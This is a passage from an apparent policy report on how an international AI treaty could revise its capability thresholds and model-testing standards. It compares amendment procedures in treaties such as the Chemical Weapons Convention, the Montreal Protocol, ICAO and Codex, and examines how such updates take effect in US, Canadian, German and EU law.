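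The parties have rarely used the procedure to change the list itself. The convention entered into force in 1997, and China Daily, quoting the OPCW, reported that the parties first changed the list in November 2019. They adopted two sets of changes, one from Canada, the Netherlands and the United States and one from Russia. The additions, which included the Novichok group of nerve agents, took effect in June 2020, more than two years after attackers used one of these agents against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England.

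Adding a nerve agent to the Chemical Weapons Convention's list is a technical matter, while adding a refrigerant to the ozone protocol's list requires ratification, probably because the treaties differ in what they demand before a substance is listed. The Convention already bans any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, listed or not, so listing one mostly adds duties to declare it and admit inspectors. Under the ozone protocol, countries can produce an unlisted substance freely, so listing it creates a new restriction on an industry.

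An AI treaty could make additions to its list less contentious in the same way. Its articles could require developers to test for any capability that might help cause mass deaths, and the annex could specify the capabilities every developer must cover. A government that ratified the treaty would already have accepted the general duty, so a new entry on self-copying would only make that duty more precise.

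### Aviation rules and notices of differences

In civil aviation, a country can depart from an international standard as long as it tells the others. The Chicago Convention of 1944 created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency whose standards on subjects such as pilots' licences and aircraft noise are in annexes to the convention. States, ICAO's technical bodies and industry groups can suggest changes. ICAO's Council, which has 36 of the 193 member states, adopts changes by a two-thirds vote, so 24 states are enough.

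Under Article 90, a new annex or an amendment takes effect within three months after the Council sends it to the member states, or later if the Council so decides. A majority of members (currently 97 states) can block it by registering disapproval. Under Article 38, a state that will not bring its own rules into line with an amended standard must notify ICAO within 60 days of the amendment's adoption, and ICAO then informs the other members.

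States cannot opt out of ICAO's rules of the air over the high seas. Article 33 also limits the opt-out, because it obliges other states to recognise a country's airworthiness certificates and pilots' licences only if the requirements behind them meet ICAO's minimum standards. The main weakness is that many states report their differences late or not at all, so the absence of a notice does not show that a state follows the standard.

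### Which procedure suits which kind of text

The times below usually start when the proposal is first officially circulated to the parties. For chemical weapons they start when the proposal is submitted, and for aviation they start after the Council has voted.

| Procedure | Who proposes | What it takes to pass or stop a change | Shortest normal time | Opt-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doping annexes | WADA | Passes unless two thirds of parties object | 90 days | Yes |
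| SOLAS annex, except Chapter I | Any party | Two thirds of those voting adopt it; more than a third of parties, or half of world tonnage, can stop it | 24 months | Yes, but others may reject the ships' certificates |
| Ozone adjustments | In practice, parties | Consensus, or two thirds with majorities of both developing and other countries | 12 months | No |
| Chemical weapons, technical changes | Any party | Passes if the council recommends it and nobody objects; otherwise the conference decides | 9 to 12 months | No |
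| Aviation annexes | States, ICAO bodies, industry | Two thirds of the Council adopt it; a majority of members can stop it | About 3 months | Yes, by notice of differences |

A capability threshold, the level at which a model becomes subject to a duty, should be the same for every party. If one country could keep a looser threshold, developers would have a reason to train their models there. The ozone procedure is the best fit for updating these thresholds because it has no opt-out and requires broad support.

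A year may be too long to wait, though. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two thirds each year. At that rate, the computation needed to build a dangerous model would fall by about a quarter during the 90-day doping procedure, by two thirds during an ozone adjustment and by almost nine tenths during a SOLAS amendment.

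The parties can reduce this problem by agreeing on several steps in advance. The ozone protocol's CFC limits tightened in 1994 and again in 1996, on dates the parties had already set. An AI treaty could lower its computation threshold by a fixed factor every year and use adjustments to correct the schedule if progress turned out faster or slower than expected.

The aviation procedure suits test methods well, because they can differ from country to country if the results are comparable, and testers will need to correct them often. A government with a better test could use it and notify the others, who could ask for evidence that it works. Where an outside organisation writes the method, the doping procedure offers similar freedom and makes clear how that organisation's changes reach the governments. The duty to test for each danger should still be in a part of the treaty that governments cannot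 opt out of.

A list of dangerous capabilities is closest in form to WADA's doping List, but letting governments opt out would do more harm than it does in sport. Sports bodies apply WADA's List even where a government has refused it, whereas a developer whose government opted out might face no other rule requiring it to test for self-copying. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better model because it lets states pass uncontroversial additions quickly and debate doubtful ones. However, its record suggests that a single objection could delay an urgent addition by many months if the conference met only once a year, so the treaty should provide for special sessions or written votes.

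The parties should also put a first version of the list and the threshold into the original treaty, even if they expect to revise both soon. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (2026) examined meetings under the Antarctic Treaty, where any voting party present can block a decision. It compared proposals to amend existing arrangements with proposals to create new ones, 366 in all since 1991. The amendments led to an adopted text at the first meeting considerably more often, while the meetings more often deferred the new arrangements or agreed to them without a formal instrument. The amendments may just have been more modest. But if revising an arrangement is easier than creating one, a rough threshold in the original treaty is more useful than a promise to negotiate one.

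### What AI treaty proposals provide

National lawmakers have usually given the job of revising thresholds to one agency. Scholefield and colleagues list the EU's AI Office under the AI Act, the US Secretary of Commerce under a 2023 executive order, and a state agency under California's bill SB 1047. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and California's governor vetoed the bill in 2024, so only the European example still applies. A legislature can take this power back by passing another law. Treaty parties would find that much harder, so they need to be more careful about whom they give the power to.

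The most detailed answer is in the draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require supervision for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. A technical body led by a Director-General would propose changes to the thresholds and other technical definitions. The body would also test models trained within the limits to check whether the limits were still safe, and keep a list of approved training techniques for the supervised runs.

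An Executive Council would oversee the technical body. At first its only members would be the United States and China. The council would decide by consensus, and each member could veto anything the technical body did.

If waiting posed a security risk, the Director-General could change a threshold immediately. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The same emergency power would cover the size of the chip clusters that need monitoring and the boundaries of prohibited research. None of the older treaties above has a procedure this fast.

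The draft is less clear about non-urgent changes. In one article the technical body "proposes" them, and in another it "may modify" the thresholds, subject to the veto. If the council said nothing, the United States and China could disagree about whether a new threshold had taken effect. The doping convention avoids this problem by stating what silence means.

Other governments would have no vote. They could recommend amendments, which the council could ignore, and attend a review conference every three years. They could not opt out either. To leave, a state would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters under supervision. The other parties could still take action against it, including military action, if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence.

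Scher and colleagues defend the small council by arguing that an agreement can respond faster if fewer parties have to approve a change, and that the United States and China dominate AI anyway. They add that requiring consensus protects the rules from short-term pressure to relax them. This is true, but it also makes it just as hard to lower a threshold that is too high. If the Director-General lowered the threshold in an emergency and one of the two governments disliked the change, the old threshold would return after a month.

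The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has a version that gives other states more power. Under its *Article XIV*, a majority of the council could approve changes to definitions and methods. Any party could propose an amendment to the treaty's articles, but a third of the parties would have to support considering it and all would have to accept it. The article also copies the rule that a proposal with the council's backing passes if no party rejects it within 90 days, but omits the step that sends a contested proposal to the conference. Because the article does not specify what happens after an objection, one government could argue that it had blocked the change for good.

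### Whether fast procedures favour the powerful

A procedure that counts silence as consent works best for governments with enough staff to review each proposal before the deadline. The United States and China can have specialists study a new testing standard within 45 days. A small state may have one official for the whole subject, and if that official is too busy to reply, the state is treated as having agreed. Large states are also more likely to write the proposals. Where a small council makes the decision, most parties take no part in it.

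Requiring ratification for every change would also favor countries with large AI developers. Such a country could keep an outdated threshold in force for itself by not ratifying the new one. Countries without large developers would still be exposed to the models built there. They would benefit from a quick update but would have little power to make the other country ratify it.

Small states' influence depends more on the voting rule than on the deadline. The ozone protocol originally required the two-thirds majority for an adjustment to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled substances, which gave the biggest consumers a great deal of power. The London Amendment of 1990, as published by the UN's environment agency (UNEP), replaced this condition with separate majorities among developing countries and among other countries. Adjustments still bound every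 party, but developing countries could now block them as a group.

In AI, opt-outs would mostly help strong states, not the weaker ones they might seem to protect. The right to refuse a testing duty for frontier models is of little use to a country where nobody trains them, and mainly benefits the few countries that are home to leading developers. For thresholds, a small state is probably better off with a rule that binds everyone and a real vote on its content.

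The objection is strongest against MIRI's draft, in which two governments could permanently change the duties of all the others. Scher and colleagues are right that a treaty without the United States and China would achieve little. That justifies giving each of them a veto, but it does not require denying the other parties a vote. A permanent change could require the consent of both countries and a majority of the remaining parties. The Director-General's emergency power could stay as it is, since a limit that expires after 30 days places little burden on the other parties and gives them time to vote in writing.

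## Making updates take effect in national law

Governments can vote to change what a treaty requires of them without changing what any developer has to do. Suppose the Conference of the Parties approves the second edition of the hypothetical Model Testing Standard, which adds a test for self-copying. Britain and Japan then have a duty to each other to apply the new test. But a British regulator can fine a company for skipping it only if British law already contains the requirement or lets the regulator impose it.

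Countries bring treaties into their own law in different ways. British and Canadian courts generally apply a treaty only once legislation has given it effect. Polish courts can apply some treaties directly, but only after ratification and official publication. Binder and Brölmann (2018), in *The Law of Treaties*, describe a 2003 Polish customs dispute about an agreement that Poland was applying provisionally, before it had ratified or officially published it. The court held that an agreement could bind Poland in its relations with other states without binding anyone inside the Polish legal order.

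Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state cannot use its own law to justify breaking a treaty. A state whose regulator cannot enforce an update therefore risks being in breach from the day the update binds it, even if the government is drafting the necessary rules as fast as it can.

### Why Canada accepted the doping List late

Parties to the UNESCO convention against doping received notice of the 2023 edition of the doping List on 1 October 2022. It took effect for most of them on 1 January 2023, but for Canada only on 20 June, according to the Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to Annexes I and II of the International Convention against Doping* (2024).

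Canada's procedure for accepting treaties probably explains the delay. Under Global Affairs Canada's *Policy on Tabling of Treaties in Parliament*, the foreign minister must table (formally present) every treaty in the House of Commons. The government then waits at least 21 sitting days before taking any legal step to bring the treaty into force. The cabinet must also authorise acceptance by an Order in Council. The wait lasts a little over four weeks when the House is sitting and much longer if a recess interrupts it.

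Most of the delay came before the waiting period began. The government tabled the 2023 edition on 16 February (openparliament.ca, 2023), four and a half months after the notice and six weeks after the edition had taken effect elsewhere. If the government had tabled it in October, Canada could probably have met the January date. The policy allows exceptions for urgent treaties, but they need the prime minister's approval.

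New editions used to bind Canada on time. The 2019 edition took effect there on 1 January 2019, the same day as for other parties, according to the Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to Annex I and II of the International Convention against Doping*. In 2013, the government tabled that year's edition in May, months after it had become binding on Canada, so Parliament was formally told of the obligation too late to influence it.

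The government appears to have changed its practice around 2021, putting parliamentary procedure ahead of speed. The 2021 edition bound Canada only on 31 March 2022, fifteen months late and three months after the next edition had replaced it (Treaty Law Division, Global Affairs Canada, *Treaty Actions Taken by Canada in 2022*, 2023). The 2024 and 2025 editions reached the House together on 3 October 2025 (openparliament.ca, 2025). By then the 2025 edition had already replaced the 2024 one and was itself due to be replaced in three months.

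These delays do little harm in sport because sports bodies apply the List anyway. But if an AI testing standard changed every year, a country as slow as Canada was in 2021 would always be enforcing an old edition.

The Rotterdam Convention regulates trade in hazardous chemicals, and changes to its list of chemicals bind every party automatically. According to Kilgallen-Asencio's *Treaty Actions Taken by Canada in 2023* (2024), one set of changes bound Canada on 22 October 2022, but the cabinet did not authorize Canada to accept it until 1 June 2023. The cabinet approved an earlier set, from 2019, more than two and a half years late. When a treaty has no opt-out, changes can bind a country before its government approves them, which makes the approval a formality. An opt-out lets a government complete its own procedures before taking on new duties, but its duties then differ from those of other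 countries.

### What American regulations may refer to

American agencies cannot write dynamic references into their regulations. Part 51 of title 1 of the Code of Federal Regulations limits each reference to the edition that the Director of the Federal Register has approved, and excludes later revisions. A regulation could therefore cite the Model Testing Standard of 1 March 2027 but not "the current edition".

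Bremer's *Incorporation by Reference in an Open-Government Age* defends the ban because it lets companies find out what the law requires on any given day, makes the agency judge for itself whether each new edition still serves the public, and gives the public a chance to comment. Bremer adds that automatic updates to a private standard could violate nondelegation, the constitutional principle that limits how far a legislature may hand its lawmaking power to others.

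The drawback is that regulations go out of date. When Bremer wrote, the code contained over 9,500 references to standards, and OSHA, the workplace safety agency, still cited crane standards from the 1960s. Agencies have found ways to accommodate newer editions. The Coast Guard can approve equipment built to a newer edition if the manufacturer shows that it performs at least as well. OSHA can treat following a newer edition as only a trivial violation.

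These methods would meet only part of an AI treaty's needs. A regulator can excuse a developer for running a newer test in place of an older one, but it cannot punish a developer for failing to run a test that the regulation does not contain. If the second edition of the Model Testing Standard added the self-copying test, the regulator would still need a new rule to require it.

The same applies to documents cited inside a standard. OSHA once considered a standard on combustible dust that required compliance with 36 other standards, some of which cited still others. The nuclear regulator has taken the view that such secondary documents are not binding unless it has incorporated them separately.

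### Why a US court would not enforce the ozone parties' decisions

The ban in part 51 applies to agencies, and Congress could make an exception to it by statute. It is less clear whether Congress could let an international conference update American law. The leading case, *NRDC v. EPA*, concerned methyl bromide, an ozone-depleting gas that farmers use to fumigate soil.

Under the Montreal Protocol, developed countries had to stop producing and importing methyl bromide by 2005, except for uses that the parties agreed were critical. The parties decided in 1997 that a country should allow new production for such uses only if existing stocks could not meet the need. In 2004 they approved 8,942 metric tons for critical uses in the United States in 2005, of which at most 7,659 could come from new production or imports. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a rule with the same figures.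 The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued, arguing that the EPA had allowed too much new production while companies still held large stocks.

The Clean Air Act lets the EPA exempt critical uses "to the extent consistent with" the protocol. The NRDC therefore argued that any rule that violated the parties' decisions also violated the act. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this argument in August 2006. The Senate had approved the protocol and Congress had passed a law to implement it, but neither had approved the later decisions. The protocol called for the parties to agree on critical uses but did not make their agreements enforceable in national courts. The judges treated the decisions as political commitments, which governments enforce by negotiating with each other.

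The court read the statute this way to avoid a constitutional question. Federal law normally needs the approval of both houses of Congress and the president's signature, and a treaty needs the approval of two thirds of the Senate. If the parties' decisions counted as law, a meeting of foreign governments could change Americans' legal duties without either process. The court did not decide whether Congress could permit this, so a statute that clearly gave such decisions legal force would raise the question directly.

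The Supreme Court reasoned similarly two years later in *Medellín v. Texas*. The International Court of Justice had ruled that the United States must review the convictions of 51 Mexicans whom police had not told of their right to contact their consulate. The United States had promised in the UN Charter to comply with that court's judgments, but the Supreme Court read this as a promise of future action by the government that did not by itself bind Texas courts. An American judge would probably treat an AI conference's approval of a new testing standard the same way.

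### How much a private body may decide

A company's framework or a private institute's standard raises a further problem in American law, because a private body writes it. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers and the miners set wages and hours for the whole industry. The court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because it gave businesses power over their competitors. A law that made every developer follow the current edition of Anthropic's policy would be open to the same objection. California's SB 53 largely avoids it, because each company writes a framework only for itself.

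Private bodies may still help make rules if a public agency keeps control. The Supreme Court confirmed this on 27 June 2025 in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) runs a fund that subsidises telephone and internet services for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Telecommunications companies pay into it at a rate that changes every quarter. A private non-profit company projects the fund's costs, and its projections count as approved if the FCC takes no action within 14 days.

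An appeals court had struck the scheme down in 2024, objecting that Congress had given the FCC too much power and the FCC had passed some of it to a private company. The Supreme Court reversed that decision six to three. It found that the law specified clearly enough whom the FCC should help and how much it should raise. The private company worked under the FCC, which appointed its board, approved its budget and could change its figures.

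The judgment makes tacit approval by a regulator look safer. A statute could probably let the Testing Institute propose each new edition and treat the regulator's silence as consent, provided the regulator had a real chance to review and change the text. But estimating a fund's costs is a much narrower task than deciding which models a company may release, so a court might examine a testing standard more closely.

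Horse racing is a closer parallel. Congress created a private authority in 2020 to write national rules on doping and racetrack safety. A federal appeals court struck this down in November 2022 because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to approve any proposed rule that was consistent with the statute, even if it disagreed with the policy. The following month, Congress gave the FTC power to change the rules, and appeals courts then accepted the rule-making arrangement. The Supreme Court told them in 2025 to reconsider their judgments in light of *Consumers' Research*. An AI regulator should therefore be able to amend a private standard simply because it thinks the standard is unwise.

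### Canada and Germany allow more

Canada's Parliament took the opposite approach to the United States when it passed the Incorporation by Reference in Regulations Act in June 2015. The Act lets regulators refer to an outside document as it stands on a particular date or "as amended from time to time". The Canadian constitution makes this easier because the courts let Parliament delegate power widely, as long as Parliament can take it back.

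Under the act, the regulator must keep the document accessible, and nobody can be punished under a text that was not accessible at the time. The act also limits a regulator's own documents to supplying incidental details or elaborating on rules already in the regulation. Without this limit, a regulator could write a one-line regulation and put the real rules in a manual that it could change without scrutiny.

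Canada also uses such references to carry out treaties, as a witness told the House of Commons justice committee (openparliament.ca). At the same hearing, a committee member with experience of commercial contracts said that drafters would typically refer only to standards with a known development process and some public input in which the parties could take part. This test would suit AI standards well.

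A Canadian regulation could thus apply the second edition of the Model Testing Standard on the day it became current, while Canada was still waiting for 21 sitting days to pass before it could accept that edition under the treaty. Developers would have to follow the new edition before other governments had the right to insist on it.

German constitutional law falls between the American and Canadian positions. The Federal Constitutional Court allows dynamic references but expects the legislature to decide the essential questions itself. In a 1983 case about benefits for former miners, it held that the state may not leave citizens entirely to rules made by unions and employers' associations they do not belong to. A German statute would have a better chance of being upheld if it named the dangers developers must test for and left only the test methods to an outside standard than if it left both.

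Germany is stricter about criminal penalties. In 2016 its constitutional court struck down an offence in the beef labelling law because the statute let a ministry decide which breaches of EU rules were crimes. People could not tell from the statute itself what was punishable. Fines under administrative law are therefore a safer way to enforce a standard that changes often.

German legislators can also avoid naming any standard. The Atomic Energy Act requires precautions that match the current state of science and technology. In 1978 the same court upheld this wording in a case about the Kalkar fast-breeder reactor, reasoning that a fixed rule would protect people less well as knowledge advanced. An AI law could use similar wording, with a published standard as evidence of what the state of science requires. However, specialists agree much less about how to test a frontier model than about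 engineering, so courts would have to settle more disputes.

### The European Union and standards that nobody can read for free

The European Union already uses a form of approved-version reference. The European Commission asks a standards body to write a standard and then decides whether to cite it in the EU's Official Journal. Only the cited edition has special legal effect, usually a presumption that a company following it complies with EU law. A new edition does not have that effect until the Commission cites it too.

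In *James Elliott Construction*, decided in October 2016, the EU's Court of Justice held that such standards form part of EU law. An Irish builder had used crushed rock under a youth centre in Dublin, and pyrite in the rock swelled and cracked the building. The dispute depended on a European standard for crushed rock. Private bodies had written the standard and its use was voluntary, but the court agreed to interpret it because the Commission had requested, supervised and cited it. By the same reasoning, EN 18286:2026, the AI quality management standard that the Commission cited in October 2026, is also part of EU law.

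Referring to a standard in law raises the question of how a text can be law if people have to buy it. An EU directive requires laboratories to measure the tar and nicotine in cigarette smoke by ISO methods. Those methods leave open the ventilation holes in the filter, which smokers partly cover with their fingers and lips, so laboratories measure less tar and nicotine than smokers inhale. Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd, a Dutch foundation that campaigns against youth smoking, wanted the regulator to use a stricter method. It argued that the ISO texts could not bind anyone because the EU had never published them.

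The court ruled in February 2022 that EU legislators may refer to ISO standards, but that a standard not published in the Official Journal cannot bind the public in general. Such a standard can still bind companies that have access to the official text through their national standards bodies. Tobacco manufacturers had that access, so they had to use the ISO methods.

In March 2024, the court ruled on free access to standards. Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit that publishes legal texts online, and Right to Know, an Irish group, had asked the Commission for four toy safety standards, and the Commission had refused, citing copyright. The court held that an overriding public interest justified disclosure, because the standards were part of EU law and people need to be able to check what the law requires. It did not decide whether copyright protected the standards. The judgment concerns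 standards that the Commission holds and has cited, so it would not directly give the public access to an ISO standard cited only in a treaty.

### Sold, secret and untranslated standards

American law makes a similar compromise. An agency may refer to a standard only if it is "reasonably available" to those it affects, and agencies have long accepted that a standard can meet this test even if people must pay to read it. Bremer compares three toy safety standards that cost $71, about $210 and about $379. A frontier developer could easily afford any of these prices, but they matter more to a researcher or a member of parliament trying to judge whether a standard is strict enough. Access is especially important before a standard is adopted, when people can still object.

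Abolishing copyright in such texts would hurt the bodies that write them. ASTM, a large American standards organisation, earned about $35 million of its $54 million in operating revenue from publications in 2010, and about $2 million from membership fees. The law has since moved towards free access. In 2023 the D.C. Circuit held that Public.Resource.Org could post standards that had become part of American law, because this non-commercial copying was fair use.

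The parties to an AI treaty can deal with the cost of access to a standard before the treaty refers to it. The treaty's secretariat could pay the Testing Institute for the right to publish each approved edition, as the US Department of Homeland Security did for a standard on collecting suspected biological agents. Bremer warns that widespread licensing could become expensive and make standards bodies dependent on governments, but these risks are less of a concern for one treaty with one or two standards. If the institute refused, the parties could ask for a free read-only copy or choose another standard.

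A harder problem is that parts of an AI testing standard may have to stay secret. Publishing test questions about making a pathogen could help people trying to make one, and developers could train their models to do well on the questions. But courts may not let secret rules bind individuals. In 2005, security staff at Vienna airport removed Gottfried Heinrich from a plane because he had tennis rackets in his hand luggage. The EU's list of forbidden objects was in a secret annex, and the Court of Justice ruled in 2009 that the annex could not impose obligations on individuals because it had not been published.

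Frontier developers are few, however, and a government can contact each of them. The American statute on publishing rules makes an exception for people who have "actual and timely notice" of the terms, and the cigarette case relied on a similar idea. A regulator could therefore publish the duty, the dangers it covers and the result that counts as a failure, and send the test questions to each developer in confidence. The published part should contain everything that a company, or a court reviewing a fine, would need to understand the duty.

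Translation can also delay an update. When the Czech Republic joined the EU in 2004, customs officers fined a wine importer, Skoma-Lux, under a regulation that the EU had not yet published in Czech. The court ruled in 2007 that the regulation could not impose obligations on people there until it was published in their language, even if they could have learned of it by other means. The cigarette judgment is less strict about publication when companies can obtain a technical standard, but drafters would be unwise to depend on that for an entire treaty.

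Canada has two official languages, and its Supreme Court has accepted that a government may sometimes refer to an untranslated document if it has a genuine reason. Standards from recognised outside bodies are the most likely to qualify. WADA avoids the problem for Canada by publishing the List in English and French, and the English text prevails if the two differ. An AI treaty could adopt the same rule for its own languages. It should also start the waiting period for an update only when the last official translation is published, or some governments will have less time than others.

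### How long the workable routes take

The table gives the time that each route adds, using examples from outside frontier testing except for one in the EU's AI Act.

| Route | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator makes an ordinary rule | Faster phase-out of CFCs, United States | About a year after the parties' decision |
| Regulator must act by a deadline | Toy safety standard, United States | 180 days after notice |
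| Rule stands unless someone objects | Aviation rules, United States | 60 days for comments, plus up to 15 to confirm |
| Automatic effect | Shipping rules, Britain | None |
| Automatic effect unless legislators object | Computation threshold in the AI Act, EU | Three months, or six if extended |
| Delay written into the agreement | International Health Regulations | 24 months, later cut to 12 |

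The safest route in the United States is an implementing statute that requires a regulator to adopt each update. The Clean Air Act does this for the ozone protocol's main limits. If the parties speed up a phase-out, the EPA must issue a matching rule. The parties agreed on a 1996 deadline for CFCs, and the EPA published its rule about a year later, in December 1993, two years before the deadline. American companies were then bound by an American rule, so the objection in *NRDC v. EPA* did not arise.

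A statute can make the regulator act faster. When ASTM revises its toy standard, it notifies the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, and the revision becomes law after 180 days unless the commission decides within 90 days that it does not improve safety. For swimming pool drain covers, the commission only has to find that a revision is in the public interest and give 30 days' notice. For all-terrain vehicles, it has up to 120 days to propose a rule and another 180 to finish it.

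The toy procedure would suit a testing standard, but the AI regulator's deadline for rejecting an edition should fall before the treaty's deadline for objections, so that the government can still opt out or vote against the edition. If the regulator rejected an edition that was already binding under the treaty, it would put its own government in breach. The toy procedure doesn't carry this risk, because no other country has a claim against the United States if the commission rejects a revision.

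Letting updates take effect automatically is the fastest route where the constitution permits it. Britain had built up a backlog of changes to shipping conventions that it had accepted but not yet put into law. In 2015 Parliament allowed ministers to write shipping regulations that refer to international texts as amended from time to time. A later change can then take effect in Britain on the same day as internationally. A government that opposes a change has to object at the IMO before the deadline, because it has no later chance to stop it.

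A legislative veto gives legislators back some control. Under the AI Act, the Commission can change the amount of computation above which the law presumes that a model poses systemic risks, and the change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object in time. In the United States, one house of Congress can't block a regulation alone, because the Supreme Court ruled out such vetoes in *INS v. Chadha* in 1983. Both houses must pass a resolution, which the president can veto. Major rules normally can't take effect for at least 60 days, which gives Congress time to act.

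These periods do not fit within the doping convention's 45 days for objections. To give legislators a real veto, a treaty would need to allow at least 90 days, and preferably 120. Notices should also not be sent just before the summer. The Canadian House of Commons usually rises in late June and returns in mid-September, so a 90-day period starting on 1 July would leave it about two weeks of sitting time.

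A delay written into the agreement gives every country the same time to prepare. The clearest example is the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations. According to a Government of Canada notice, amendments from May 2022 took effect after 24 months, and states had 18 months to reject them. A state that could not change its laws in time could declare this and take up to another year. Even without the extra year, these amendments took as long as a SOLAS amendment.

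The 2022 amendments to the International Health Regulations cut the time before later amendments take effect to 12 months, and some countries have struggled with the shorter period. Amendments adopted in June 2024 took effect for most states on 19 September 2025. Canada's government did not table them until 27 February 2026 (openparliament.ca, 2026), and they entered into force for Canada on 19 May, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and the International Health Regulations (IHR)*. Australia tabled them in November 2024, but the parliamentary inquiry lapsed when the House was dissolved in March 2025, according to the Joint Standing Committee on Treaties' *Treaty being considered*.

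A longer delay might not have helped, since Canada took almost 21 months just to table the amendments. For a test of frontier models, six months is a reasonable compromise if each party must pass its implementing statute before ratifying the treaty. That would match the American toy procedure and the longest period under the AI Act. A party that needed more time could ask for a single extension of, say, three months if it named the rule it still had to change and its developers ran the new test voluntarily in the meantime.

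## What to do when the author changes the text alone

A dynamic reference can bind a government to an edition it would never have chosen, even if the government has its statute ready and six months to prepare. The other kinds of reference prevent this, but they can't make an author maintain its text, so the parties still have a problem if the author abandons the text or hands it to someone else.

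### Six kinds of change

The table sorts an author's changes by their effect on the treaty.

| What the author does | Who is harmed | How a party would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Weakens the text | People exposed to the danger, and states that rely on tests done abroad | A line-by-line comparison of the editions; fewer models failing |
| Makes it stricter | Developers that cannot meet it yet, and states with few inspectors | Complaints and requests for more time |
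| Widens its scope | Organisations that it newly covers and that had no part in the debate | Changed definitions; questions from organisations new to the regulator |
| Replaces it under a new name | Parties that want to enforce the duty, because others can dispute whether it survives | No further editions under the old title |
| Splits it into rival versions | Developers that operate in several countries, and states that accept each other's test results | Test reports that cite different texts |
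| Withdraws it | Regulators, who are left with a text that nobody corrects | A withdrawal notice, or unanswered questions |

An author can weaken a standard without deleting anything from it. The invented Testing Institute, for example, could keep every test but raise the score at which a model fails. It could also leave the tests unchanged and widen the standard by redefining "developer" to include anyone who modifies an existing model. A university laboratory might then have to run the same tests as a large company. Anyone comparing editions therefore has to read the definitions and scoring rules as closely as the list of tests.

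A single edition can also weaken some requirements and tighten others. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite was weaker on pausing and stricter on public reporting. The treaty's secretariat should publish a comparison of each new edition with the last, because small governments are unlikely to make their own.

### Food standards adopted by two votes

The Codex Alimentarius Commission writes international food standards for two UN agencies, the Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Health Organization. Countries may ignore these standards, but the World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety measures has given them legal weight since January 1995. Rules that conform to a Codex standard are presumed to comply with the agreement, and a country with stricter rules must be able to justify them scientifically. The agreement does not list particular standards or editions, so Codex can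 extend the agreement's effects by adopting new standards or editions.

In July 1995 the Codex Alimentarius Commission considered limits for residues of five growth hormones in meat. The EU banned such hormones, and a limit would imply that meat below it was safe. Spain, on behalf of the EU's members, moved to adjourn the debate. The commission's report records that the motion failed by 28 votes to 31, with 5 abstentions. The members then agreed to an American request for a secret ballot and adopted the limits by 33 votes to 29, with 7 abstentions. The European Community's observer objected that a secret vote contradicted the commission's decision to become more transparent.

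The EU kept its ban. A British minister told Parliament that October that Codex limits were not binding and that the ban also applied to imports, according to Hansard (1995). The United States and Canada challenged the ban at the WTO the following year. The panel held that it did not matter whether Codex had adopted a standard by consensus or by a narrow majority. On appeal in 1998, the Appellate Body gave governments more freedom to choose a higher level of protection than Codex, provided a scientific risk assessment supported it, but found that the EU's assessment did not support the ban. The EU still would not lift the ban, and from 1999 it accepted American and Canadian retaliation against its exports instead.

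The 2012 vote on ractopamine, a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle leaner, was even closer. The limits had been waiting for final adoption since 2010. The US Department of Agriculture's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012) describes three votes. This time the EU asked for a secret ballot, and members agreed by 92 to 41. They then decided by 68 to 64 to vote on adoption, and adopted the limits by 69 to 67, with seven abstentions according to WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug*.

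The EU and eight other countries recorded reservations. In 3tres3's *Statement by the EU on ractopamine* (2012), the EU cites its food safety agency's view that there was too little data to propose any limit. EU agriculture ministers deplored the vote that October, as Agence Europe's *Council concerned at authorisation for Ractopamine* (2012) reported, and the ban on treated meat stayed in place. The Council of the European Union's *Follow up to the adoption of a standard setting maximum residual levels* (2012) contains a draft of the ministers' conclusions, which also proposed changes to how Codex adopts standards. Codex could drop a draft standard early if consensus was out of reach, hold it at the last step until consensus emerged, or require a large majority.

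There is a reasonable case for the votes. An independent expert committee had found the residues safe, and the United States thought that most of the opposition had little to do with science. A consensus rule would have let the EU block the limits indefinitely. Codex did hold its limits for another drug, a cattle growth hormone, at the final step from 1995 until at least 2012. But a large share of members would not apply the standards that passed by narrow votes, so Codex gained little of the uniformity those standards were meant to provide.

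A simple majority can still adopt a standard. In 2023 the commission adopted limits for zilpaterol, another growth promoter, by 88 votes to 49 with 11 abstentions, according to USDA's *Report of the United States Delegate to the 46th Session* (2023). The EU and China were among the opponents. The EU had again proposed holding the limits at the last step, and Britain had suggested a footnote that might let members decline to accept them, but neither idea won enough support.

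The EU had seats, votes and allies in Codex and still lost. It could absorb the consequences, but a smaller economy might not be able to. The WTO reference to Codex is also awkward for safety, because it makes the stricter country justify its rules. If an AI treaty gave the Model Testing Standard the same weight, and the Testing Institute dropped its chemical weapons test by two votes, any government that still required the test would have to justify it. The treaty should state that the standard is a minimum and that stricter national rules need no justification.

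### Energy Star, an agreement that depended on one agency

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched the Energy Star label for efficient products in 1992. Under an agreement with the United States, the EU used the label for office equipment from 2001. The third and last version of that agreement is in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 13 November 2012* (2012).

The EPA could not change the shared specifications alone, because the agreement copied them into an annex that the EPA and the European Commission had to amend jointly. Either could propose a change at least 60 days before a meeting of their joint committee. The proposal had to show that the change would save significant energy, describe industry's view of it and suggest a start date. The other side could object, for instance because the change would give one company unfair market power. *Regulation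 (EU) No 174/2013 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013) also required the Commission to consult a board of national officials, manufacturers, environmental groups and consumer organisations.

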